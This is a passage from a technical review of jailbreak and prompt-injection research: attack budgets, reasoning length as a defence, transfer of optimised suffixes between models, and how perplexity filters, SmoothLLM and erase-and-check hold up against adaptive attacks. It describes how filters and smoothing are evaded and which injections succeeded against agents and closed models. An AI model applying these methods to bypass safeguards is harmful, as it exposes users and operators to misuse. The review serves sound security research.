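He et al. object to comparing attacks only by FLOPs. Outsiders usually don't know how much compute a closed model uses, and two attacks with equal FLOPs may send very different numbers of queries to the target. They propose comparing attacks by the number of replies each requests from the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts, led after five queries with 60.5% success, compared with 43.5% for sending randomly altered copies of the same prompt. After 100 queries, the random method led by 96% to 91.5%. The ranking of attacks can therefore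 depend on the budget, even when everyone uses the same unit.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

A developer can also use more compute on each answer by having a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it replies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning also protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against attacks, without adversarial training for the tasks.

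In the main tests, the model received a maths problem and an instruction to ignore the text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose at first, perhaps because a model with very little time to reason couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. Longer reasoning also helped the model ignore instructions planted in web pages.

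The researchers also let attackers optimise embedding vectors directly, as Fort did. Attacks with a few unrestricted vectors succeeded almost every time. When the researchers limited the vectors to the length of ordinary embeddings, longer reasoning helped the model resist, but attacks with enough vectors still worked well.

Forty people then tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers also tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

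| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (longest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the work for human attackers, but levels 2 to 4 were about equally hard. Each level's average is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 successful prompts.

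Longer reasoning gave little protection when a language model rewrote harmful requests. The attacker model usually found a successful wording within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to weak resistance, because many rewritten questions no longer broke OpenAI's rules. Their grader compared the answer with the original request, so it could count useful general information as a success. Ehghaghi and colleagues' judge was given only the rewritten prompt. Both methods can count a harmless exchange as a jailbreak.

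Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks more successful, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. The researchers suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. But confusing inputs could cause both long reasoning and errors, so this isn't evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

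### When an attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. Its success rate at protecting secrets in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models. The prompt in the injection test explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions, so longer reasoning may mainly help a model apply a clear rule.

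The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the injected instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20%. A simple calculation shows why length matters here. If each reasoning token has a chance q of revealing something harmful, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is

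1 − (1 − q)^L

With q at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a secret may need it to appear only once in the reasoning, even if the final answer leaves it out. A stray sentence there doesn't help an attacker who wants to change the final answer, unless the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation where models could call outside software during reasoning, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the token limit rose to 8,000.

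Wu and colleagues mostly used simple attacks, not optimised ones. An attacker who optimises a suffix against a reasoning model has to account for the reasoning as well as the prompt. If each check of a candidate suffix includes 1,000 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token prompt, it takes about 11 times as much compute as a check on the prompt alone. Longer reasoning also increases the compute the developer uses on every question. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 16,000 reasoning tokens take at least 10^15 FLOPs, about 1% of the smaller budget in *Claudini*.

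### Reasoning needs some resistance to build on

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer reasoning helps only if the model can still understand the attacked input. It cites tests by Zaremba and colleagues that used images altered to fool another company's model. The images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning reduced that only to 39%.

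To test the idea, the researchers compared three models that accept images, with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training. The attacker used gradients to alter an image to try to make the model write a chosen sentence. The researchers measured the token-forcing loss with and without an instruction to ignore text in the image. After 300 steps, the instruction had raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with extensive training, which made the attack much harder. For the moderately trained model, the instruction barely changed the loss, from 7.0 to 7.2. The attack succeeded against the model with no adversarial training when the instruction was present, and the loss was 2.0 without the instruction.

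This test didn't vary the length of the reasoning, and each figure averages only two runs. McDonald and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length more directly, using a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model on altered images. Longer reasoning helped little until they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, after which it helped much more. Altering pixels gives an attacker far more freedom than choosing tokens, so these results may not carry over to text suffixes.

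Reasoning also offers little protection against an attacker who can change a model's internal activations. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), two reasoning models were less resistant to such an attack than 12 models with specific defences.

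## Experiments on transfer between models

GCG needs a model's weights, and even the gradient-free searches need its probabilities or many replies. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot may have none of these. They can prepare an attack on a surrogate, an open model they run privately, and hope that the attack also works on the chatbot.

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things:

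- Transfer between prompts means that a suffix optimised for one request also works on others. This saves the attacker from repeating the search, but they still need access to the model.
- Transfer between models means that a string also works on a model it was not optimised on. This removes the need for access.
- Transfer of a method means that a search algorithm developed on one model also works when someone runs it afresh on another, as the agent-written algorithms in *Claudini* did. The attacker needs the new model's weights or replies each time.

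Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a suffix that works on hundreds of requests to one model may have no effect on a different model.

### The early claims

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna together, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to five commercial models.

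| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

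In the last row, the attacker gets four tries per request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. A single short suffix never worked on more than half of the requests. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often replied with a request for clarification.

More optimisation didn't always improve transfer. In the run on four source models, transfer to the commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models didn't rise. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

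### The dispute over universality

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested on 13 open models whether a suffix found on one model would work on almost any other, as many readers had concluded from these results. They used the same combinations of source models, ran each search three times, and measured how much the suffix raised the success rate over the request alone.

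The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family.

Measuring the gain over the success rate without an attack avoids the common error of counting ordinary compliance as transfer. Biswas and colleagues report that suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 47% of requests to a Mistral-7B model, but Sadasivan and colleagues counted 43% of requests to a Mistral-7B model as successes with no attack. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the apparent transfer could be ordinary compliance.

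Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points, so the failure of these suffixes on other models is weak evidence about transfer. Their finding that suffixes from Vicuna failed to transfer is more informative, because GCG works reliably on Vicuna itself.

Meade and colleagues attribute the resistant models' robustness to preference training. Models that had only learned to imitate good replies were much easier to attack, even when they refused most plain requests. But preference training made Tulu 3 easier to attack in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests.

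The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They accept that some suffixes may transfer to the resistant models, but object that GCG doesn't find such suffixes reliably. The journal version has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

### What predicts transfer

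*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* describes a much larger experiment on transfer between prompts. For each of four models, the researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

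For each combination, they measured how far the suffix moved the model's internal vector away from the refusal direction r, which separates harmful from harmless requests. They call this the suffix push:

push = a · r − a′ · r

Here a is the vector at the end of the request alone, and a′ is the vector with the suffix added. If the suffix reduces the dot product with r from 5 to 2, the push is 3. They also measured how far the suffix moved the vector perpendicular to r.

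In a statistical model that included the other measures, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B, 31 on Vicuna-13B and 37 on Llama-2-7B, but by only 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. Movement at right angles to the push had smaller effects, which were positive on two models and negative on the other two. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

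Using these findings improved the attack modestly. Rewarding GCG for a larger push on Llama-3.2-1B raised the success rate across prompts from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. A reward for movement at right angles raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 successes to 53. The strongest rewards made both attacks worse.

*AnchorRep* (2026) offers more evidence of overfitting. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failures, worked in 71% of attempts on other prompts, compared with 46% for suffixes with a lower loss. But suffixes from only ten steps of search transferred 30% of the time, so stopping as early as possible doesn't give the best transfer. The difficulty of the requests could also explain part of the difference, because a search on a difficult request may end with a high loss but still produce a suffix strong enough for easier ones.

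#### Does the source or the target matter more?

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* also tested transfer between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. Successes in the second direction were so rare that none of the measures predicted them.

The asymmetry may only reflect Qwen's weakness as a target. Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, and Llama 3.2 was much harder. The asymmetry therefore doesn't show that a well-defended surrogate produces better attacks.

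A fairer test keeps the target the same and changes the source. Biswas and colleagues did this with suffixes from Llama-2 and Vicuna. On Falcon, Mistral, MPT and GPT-3.5, changing the source changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, while rates ranged from 20% to 49% across targets. The suffixes had only limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

### Injected instructions for AI agents

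Agents are a harder test of transfer because the model has to carry out a specific action, not just start a forbidden reply. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. An attack succeeds only if a program confirms that the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by sending a particular email.

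The main tests paired ordinary user tasks with attacker goals in 80 combinations. GCG optimised 15 tokens before and 15 after a plain statement of the attacker's goal. The researchers discarded any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. They compared GCG with TAP, which used GPT-5 to write and revise the injected text.

On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23% of trials with strings optimised for one task and 24% with universal strings. TAP succeeded in 45% of trials with either kind of string. Using gradients did little to improve GCG. In two of the four environments, random token swaps worked about 33% of the time and gradient-guided swaps about 25%.

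TAP was also faster. Each single-task run took 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG, and universal strings took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9 for GCG. These times are a poor measure of the compute OpenAI used to run GPT-5, and TAP depended heavily on that model. When the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced it as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate fell from 45% to 11%.

Hofer and colleagues then tried the GCG strings from Qwen3-4B on seven other models, without any further search.

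| Target | Strings for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The success rates on Qwen3-4B are much higher here than in the main test because the researchers used only 20 combinations on which GCG had already worked. This was sensible, since a string that fails on its source model has no success to transfer, but it exaggerates the drop between the source model and the others. Universal strings kept about three-quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, while single-task strings kept only 40%.

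Some of the transfer success within the Qwen family may not come from the optimised tokens. Every injection contains the attacker's goal in plain words, and on Qwen3-4B a plain instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in team chat and 20% in banking. The transfer figures include any such successes.

Model family mattered more than size. The success rate hardly fell from the 32- to the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the attacks almost never worked on GPT-5-mini. Companies may have trained their closed models specifically to resist prompt injection, though, so family might not be the cause. The test also used only one source model, and Hofer and colleagues note that optimising on several at once could improve transfer. Ehghaghi and colleagues report a transfer rate of 15%, but their paper is inconsistent about which model was the source.

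Automated attacks sometimes succeeded against GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When TAP could query it directly, single-task and universal injections each succeeded in about 5% of trials. At least one attempt succeeded on 14% of the task combinations with single-task injections and 30% with universal ones. TAP searched again using GPT-5's own responses, so this is transfer of the attack method, not of individual injections. False claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B, while the injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary documents or necessary steps in the user's task.

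Other evidence on transfer to closed models is mixed. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They also cite an attack that uses reinforcement learning to produce transferable suffixes and has high success rates on several leading models. The failure of GCG strings from one small model therefore doesn't show that closed models are safe from suffixes in general.

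### Broader searches

If a low loss on the source model predicts transfer poorly, attackers may do better by choosing among several suffixes. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides GCG's usual 500 steps among several searches. Its method, BOSS, runs ten searches of 30 steps each, continues four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each, and picks one suffix from all 14 results.

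BOSS first keeps the suffixes that bring the most training requests below a loss threshold, then ranks them by a mixture of average loss and the average over the worst half of the requests. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1 on four requests, and another has 0.7 on all four. The first has a lower average loss (0.6 versus 0.7) but a higher average over its worst two requests (1.1 versus 0.7), so the second is more likely to work on every request.

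Xiao and colleagues optimised each suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. The table shows success rates for GCG with and without BOSS, using two source models.

| Target | From Llama-2, GCG | From Llama-2, with BOSS | From Yi, GCG | From Yi, with BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.7% (source) | 78.7% (source) | 6.5% | 17.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.8% | 82.2% | 70.5% (source) | 81.0% (source) |
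| Qwen2-7B | 72.2% | 86.0% | 58.0% | 84.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 75.0% | 52.0% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.0% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 56.7% | 42.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 76.5% |

BOSS improved every result, but the choice of final suffix seems to matter more than the breadth of the search. The average transfer rate from Llama-2 was about 56% when BOSS used its special ranking only to decide which suffixes to continue and picked the final one by average loss, compared with 53% for ordinary GCG. When BOSS used the ranking only for the final choice, the rate was about 66%, close to the full method's 69%.

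Comparing source models supports the view that transfer depends most on the target. Suffixes from Llama-2 worked well on Yi, but few from Yi worked on Llama-2. On the six targets that were never a source, ordinary GCG averaged 53% with suffixes from Llama-2 and 49% with those from Yi. Rates for individual targets ranged from 6% to 87%. The Yi results need some caution because their standard deviations are marked as placeholders in the paper's caption.

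The prompt also helps the attack. Each request is followed by an instruction to start the reply with the target opening, so the optimised tokens don't have to produce that opening alone. Xiao and colleagues report no results for this prompt without the optimised tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction raised success on GPT-4 from 8% to 13% without any suffix.

This may partly explain why transfer to Gemini looks much better here than in Hofer and colleagues' tests. A jailbreak can also succeed with many different replies, while an attack on an agent requires one particular action. The models may also differ, because Xiao and colleagues name the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in describing their experiment.

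BOSS cut the search time on Llama-2 from 471 to 195 minutes. Both searches make 500 updates, so the speedup must come from something other than fewer updates, such as running several searches in parallel. The shorter time is therefore not evidence of fewer FLOPs.

### A hundred attempts per request

An attacker can also skip the search and generate many suffixes that resemble ones that have worked. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues had published. Three-quarters came from Gemma-2-2B and the rest from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The network learns to compress each suffix into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from them. Feeding it random numbers then produces new suffixes, which don't depend on the request.

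With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 96% of 100 requests to Llama-2-13B, although none of the training suffixes came from that model. With one suffix per request, it succeeded on 5%. The last column shows the expected success rate after N attempts, 1 − 0.95^N, if each attempt independently had a 5% chance.

| Suffixes tried per request | Reported success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
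|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The close match suggests that the high success rate comes mostly from trying many weak suffixes. With more suffixes, the match is less close and the reported rate is somewhat lower, probably because some requests are harder than others. A repeat of the experiment with five random seeds gave an average success rate of 98.6% with 100 suffixes.

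This makes the comparison with GCG misleading. GCG succeeded on 22% of requests to the same model, but with only one suffix per request. It was therefore about four times as successful as SALSA on a single attempt, although it had the advantage of optimising directly on Llama-2-13B.

#### What the attempts cost

Rajput and Subramanyam report a generation time of 0.041 seconds per request, compared with 367 seconds for GCG. The 0.041 seconds doesn't include training, the original GCG searches or the target model's replies.

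Training the network takes far less compute than the original searches did. Making 1,000 passes over 1,686 short strings takes very roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOPs for a network of this size. One GCG run with default settings on a 2-billion-parameter model uses about 10^17 FLOPs, so even 300 such runs would use about 3 × 10^19. The attacker doesn't have to run these searches while the published collection still works, but someone will have to repeat them if newer models resist the old suffixes.

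Generating 100 replies of 256 tokens each with a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 10^15 FLOPs, plus whatever a judge needs to check them. That is still less than 1% of the compute for a default GCG run on the same model, so SALSA needs little compute per request even counting the retries. However, sending up to 100 suspicious prompts per request to a hosted service makes the attacker easier to detect.

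#### Newer targets

Llama-2 dates from 2023, so success against it is weak evidence about current models. On GPT-4o, from 2024, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests with 100 suffixes per request. Choosing the same number of suffixes at random from the training collection, without a network, succeeded on 32%. With only 100 requests, the difference could be due to chance (a standard test for two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.06).

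SALSA also reached 100% on three newer open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B. But Rajput and Subramanyam don't show how often the judge would mark at least one of 100 replies to the plain request as harmful. With that many tries, even rare compliance or judging errors could account for much of the reported success.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect generated suffixes to work. If the network's distribution of suffixes is close to that of the training collection, the average success of a single suffix must be close too:

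|success of new suffixes − success of old suffixes| ≤ D

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no strings in common. If a network mostly generates new strings, D is close to 1 and the inequality rules out almost nothing, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

### Why strings transfer at all

A shared tokenizer should make transfer easier, because the target receives exactly the tokens that the attacker optimised, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models that split the same text into different tokens. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a tokenizer, yet Meade and colleagues found no transfer between them.

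Shared training data is another possible cause of transfer. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. In another of their tests, suffixes from a LLaMA model fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer rate. But if imitation of ChatGPT were the main reason, Vicuna should be a better surrogate for GPT-3.5 than Llama-2, and Biswas and colleagues found success rates of 20% from Vicuna and 21% from Llama-2. Zou and colleagues' suffixes may instead have worked well because GPT-3.5 was easy to attack.

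Using several source models seems to help more consistently. AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier suffix generator, succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o when its training suffixes came from Llama-2 alone. That rose to 22% after Rajput and Subramanyam added suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco. A string or collection that works on several models is less likely to depend on features specific to one of them.

Models might also represent text in similar ways, so that a suffix has a similar internal effect in each. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that triggers for GPT-2 lay close to their target text in the model's internal space, so the model seemed to process them as meaningful text rather than gibberish. This observation was limited to GPT-2, and the paper left transfer between models as an open problem.

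Later work gives this explanation some support. Suffixes that pushed further away from refusal were more likely to succeed, both within Qwen and when transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Attention hijacking, which Ben-Tov and colleagues observed in several model families, could be another shared mechanism. *AnchorRep* tests the idea more directly, with a defence that pushes internal representations apart to prevent transfer. The defended model resisted every suffix from the shortened searches, but this could also be because the extra training simply made it refuse more often.

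Even if two models have similar mechanisms, the same string may not trigger both. For example, both models may have a refusal direction, but a given suffix may push activations strongly against it in one model and hardly at all in the other. A direct test would measure this effect for the same suffixes in many pairs of models and check whether a large effect in one model predicts a large effect in the other.

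## Tests of defences

Strings optimised on one model often fail on another, even within the same family. This makes it easy to overrate a defence, because almost any change to a model can stop strings optimised on the old version from working. A fairer test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and searches again with it in place.

### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so an operator can reject prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that rejects a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. A second version measures perplexity in windows of ten tokens and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high.

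Measuring perplexity in windows helps because averaging over a long prompt can mask a short suffix. Suppose ordinary text has an average loss of 3 per token, a perplexity of 20, and a 20-token suffix has an average loss of 10.3, a perplexity of about 30,000. After 80 ordinary tokens, the suffix raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to 87, but in a 1,000-token email it raises the perplexity only to 23. In both cases, a window inside the suffix still has a perplexity of about 30,000.

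Perplexity filtering takes very little compute. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a service might need no extra computation, because the model already calculates the token probabilities. False alarms are a bigger problem, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

An attacker can respond by adding perplexity to the search objective. In *Baseline Defenses*, it was hard to meet both goals with GCG, and the attack succeeded less often. When perplexity had a small weight, the strings GCG produced almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed filter less often.

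Later searches largely overcame this difficulty. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report success rates above 93% on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B with perplexity below 33. Their early attempts achieved low perplexity by repeating one token dozens of times or using nonsense that only the target model scored as fluent. They fixed this by averaging perplexity over several models and penalising repetition. Llama-2 often wrote the forced opening and then refused, so they also changed the search to make the model imitate, after the first few tokens, a copy of itself that they had fine-tuned to comply.

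Fluent suffixes can take little compute to find. Those in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), an adaptive attack pushed perplexity well below that of natural prompts. A filter could also reject suspiciously predictable text, but an attacker could then aim for the normal range. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rewords the request itself, which leaves no separate suffix to detect.

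### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing about 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. It then classifies each reply as harmful or harmless and returns one from the larger group.

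If the changes break the attack in each copy with probability α, the chance of a safe result is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it works only 15% of the time. Voting therefore makes a good chance better and a poor chance worse.

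With more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama-2. With two copies, it fell to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

Robey and colleagues point out that the defence needs at most about 20 replies per prompt, while GCG needs 256,000 queries per suffix. But the operator has to generate those replies for every request, including harmless ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 100-token prompts and 256-token replies, running nine extra copies of each prompt uses as much compute over 8,000 requests as one default GCG run. The random changes also make the model less accurate. Changing 5% of characters lowered Llama-2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

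To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no harm. As their main text describes it, this would return the jailbroken reply exactly when the random changes had broken the attack.

#### Where the guarantee fails

The formula guarantees a result only if α is known. Robey and colleagues derive α by assuming that every attack fails once k or more characters of its suffix have changed, and works otherwise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that this assumption rarely holds, and replace it with a probability estimated from measured attacks. Their approach is more realistic, but the guarantee then applies only to attacks that resemble the measured ones.

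An attack that works through its meaning can still work with many spelling mistakes, so α is close to zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such attacks on six models and found that the models mostly behaved the same with SmoothLLM as without it. On two of the six, the attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM, by up to 14 percentage points.

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against the same attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models, and its last column gives each defence's average delay across all the tests. WildGuard is a language model trained to detect harmful prompts.

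| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | Template with random search | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% | 85% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 46% | 85% | 0.09 s |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 38% | 51% | 38.8 s |
| WildGuard | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2.3 s |

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success of the template attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues to nearly zero. In these tests, the attack still succeeded against SmoothLLM on 80% of requests to Qwen and 69% of requests to Vicuna. The two studies used different judges and settings, which could explain part of the gap. WildGuard looks like the best defence, but none of these attacks was designed to fool it.

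#### Adapting without gradients

SmoothLLM's random character changes prevent GCG from computing gradients through the whole system. Robey and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on a stand-in that changes tokens instead of characters, then tried them on the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This mainly tests whether suffixes transfer from the stand-in to SmoothLLM, and a search that scores candidates by SmoothLLM's replies might do better.

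*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which describes a newer defence of this kind, has a similar gap. It states that only black-box attacks can adapt to a system without gradients, and then uses only PAIR, although random search doesn't need gradients either and did about as well as GCG in Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence with a guarantee that holds however long the attacker searches. The method removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and uses a filter to classify each shortened version as safe or harmful. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

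Suppose a service forbids the request "play the violin", and its filter detects those words. An attacker finds that adding "blue door" makes the filter label the whole text as safe. With d = 3, the method checks the following texts.

| Tokens erased | Text checked | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play the violin blue door | safe |
| 1 | play the violin blue | safe |
| 2 | play the violin | harmful |

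The attacker could replace "blue door" with any other suffix of up to three tokens, and one of the checked texts would still be the plain request. The guarantee therefore holds for every such suffix, including ones that no search has found. It does not cover longer suffixes, because erasing three tokens would leave at least one token of the attack.

A guarantee against suffix attacks has to cover every suffix length up to the limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. This removes a two-token suffix, but if the suffix is only one token long, it also deletes the last token of the request.

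The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, because the guarantee covers only requests that the filter detects in their plain form. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% when they prompted Llama 2 to act as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task.

#### The cost of checking everything

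The number of checks grows in proportion to d for suffixes, and much faster if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. The table gives the number of checks for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 adversarial tokens.

| Position of the adversarial tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

Even with DistilBERT on an A100, checking a prompt for up to two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds, while checking for up to four took 4.6 seconds and up to six took 28 seconds.

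More checks also give the filter more chances to reject a safe prompt. With d = 20, which means 21 checks, the method still accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had also trained on shortened safe prompts. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts, but errors on nearly identical texts are not independent.

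A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. It detected over 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but the attack had targeted the plain filter, not this version. A suffix that still worked after losing some of its tokens could evade detection much more often, because the random sample contains the request without the suffix only about 30% of the time.

The certificate also doesn't cover rewording. If an attacker asks for "a tune on the smallest bowed instrument", deleting words won't produce "play the violin". *Breaking the Assumptions* makes the same objection to erase-and-check as to SmoothLLM, since both defences assume the attacker adds something to an otherwise unchanged request.

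### Training against attacks on internal states

A developer can also train the model to resist attacks, but finding a new suffix for every training example takes a lot of compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attackers succeeded more often as both sides kept doubling their compute. Extra safety training made one Qwen model easier to attack with GCG.

Attacking the model's internal vectors during training takes much less compute. The developer uses gradients to change the vectors so that a harmful reply becomes more likely, then trains the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens of text, ten gradient steps on the vectors use about 2.8 × 10^13 FLOPs, about 1/13,000 of the compute for a default GCG run.

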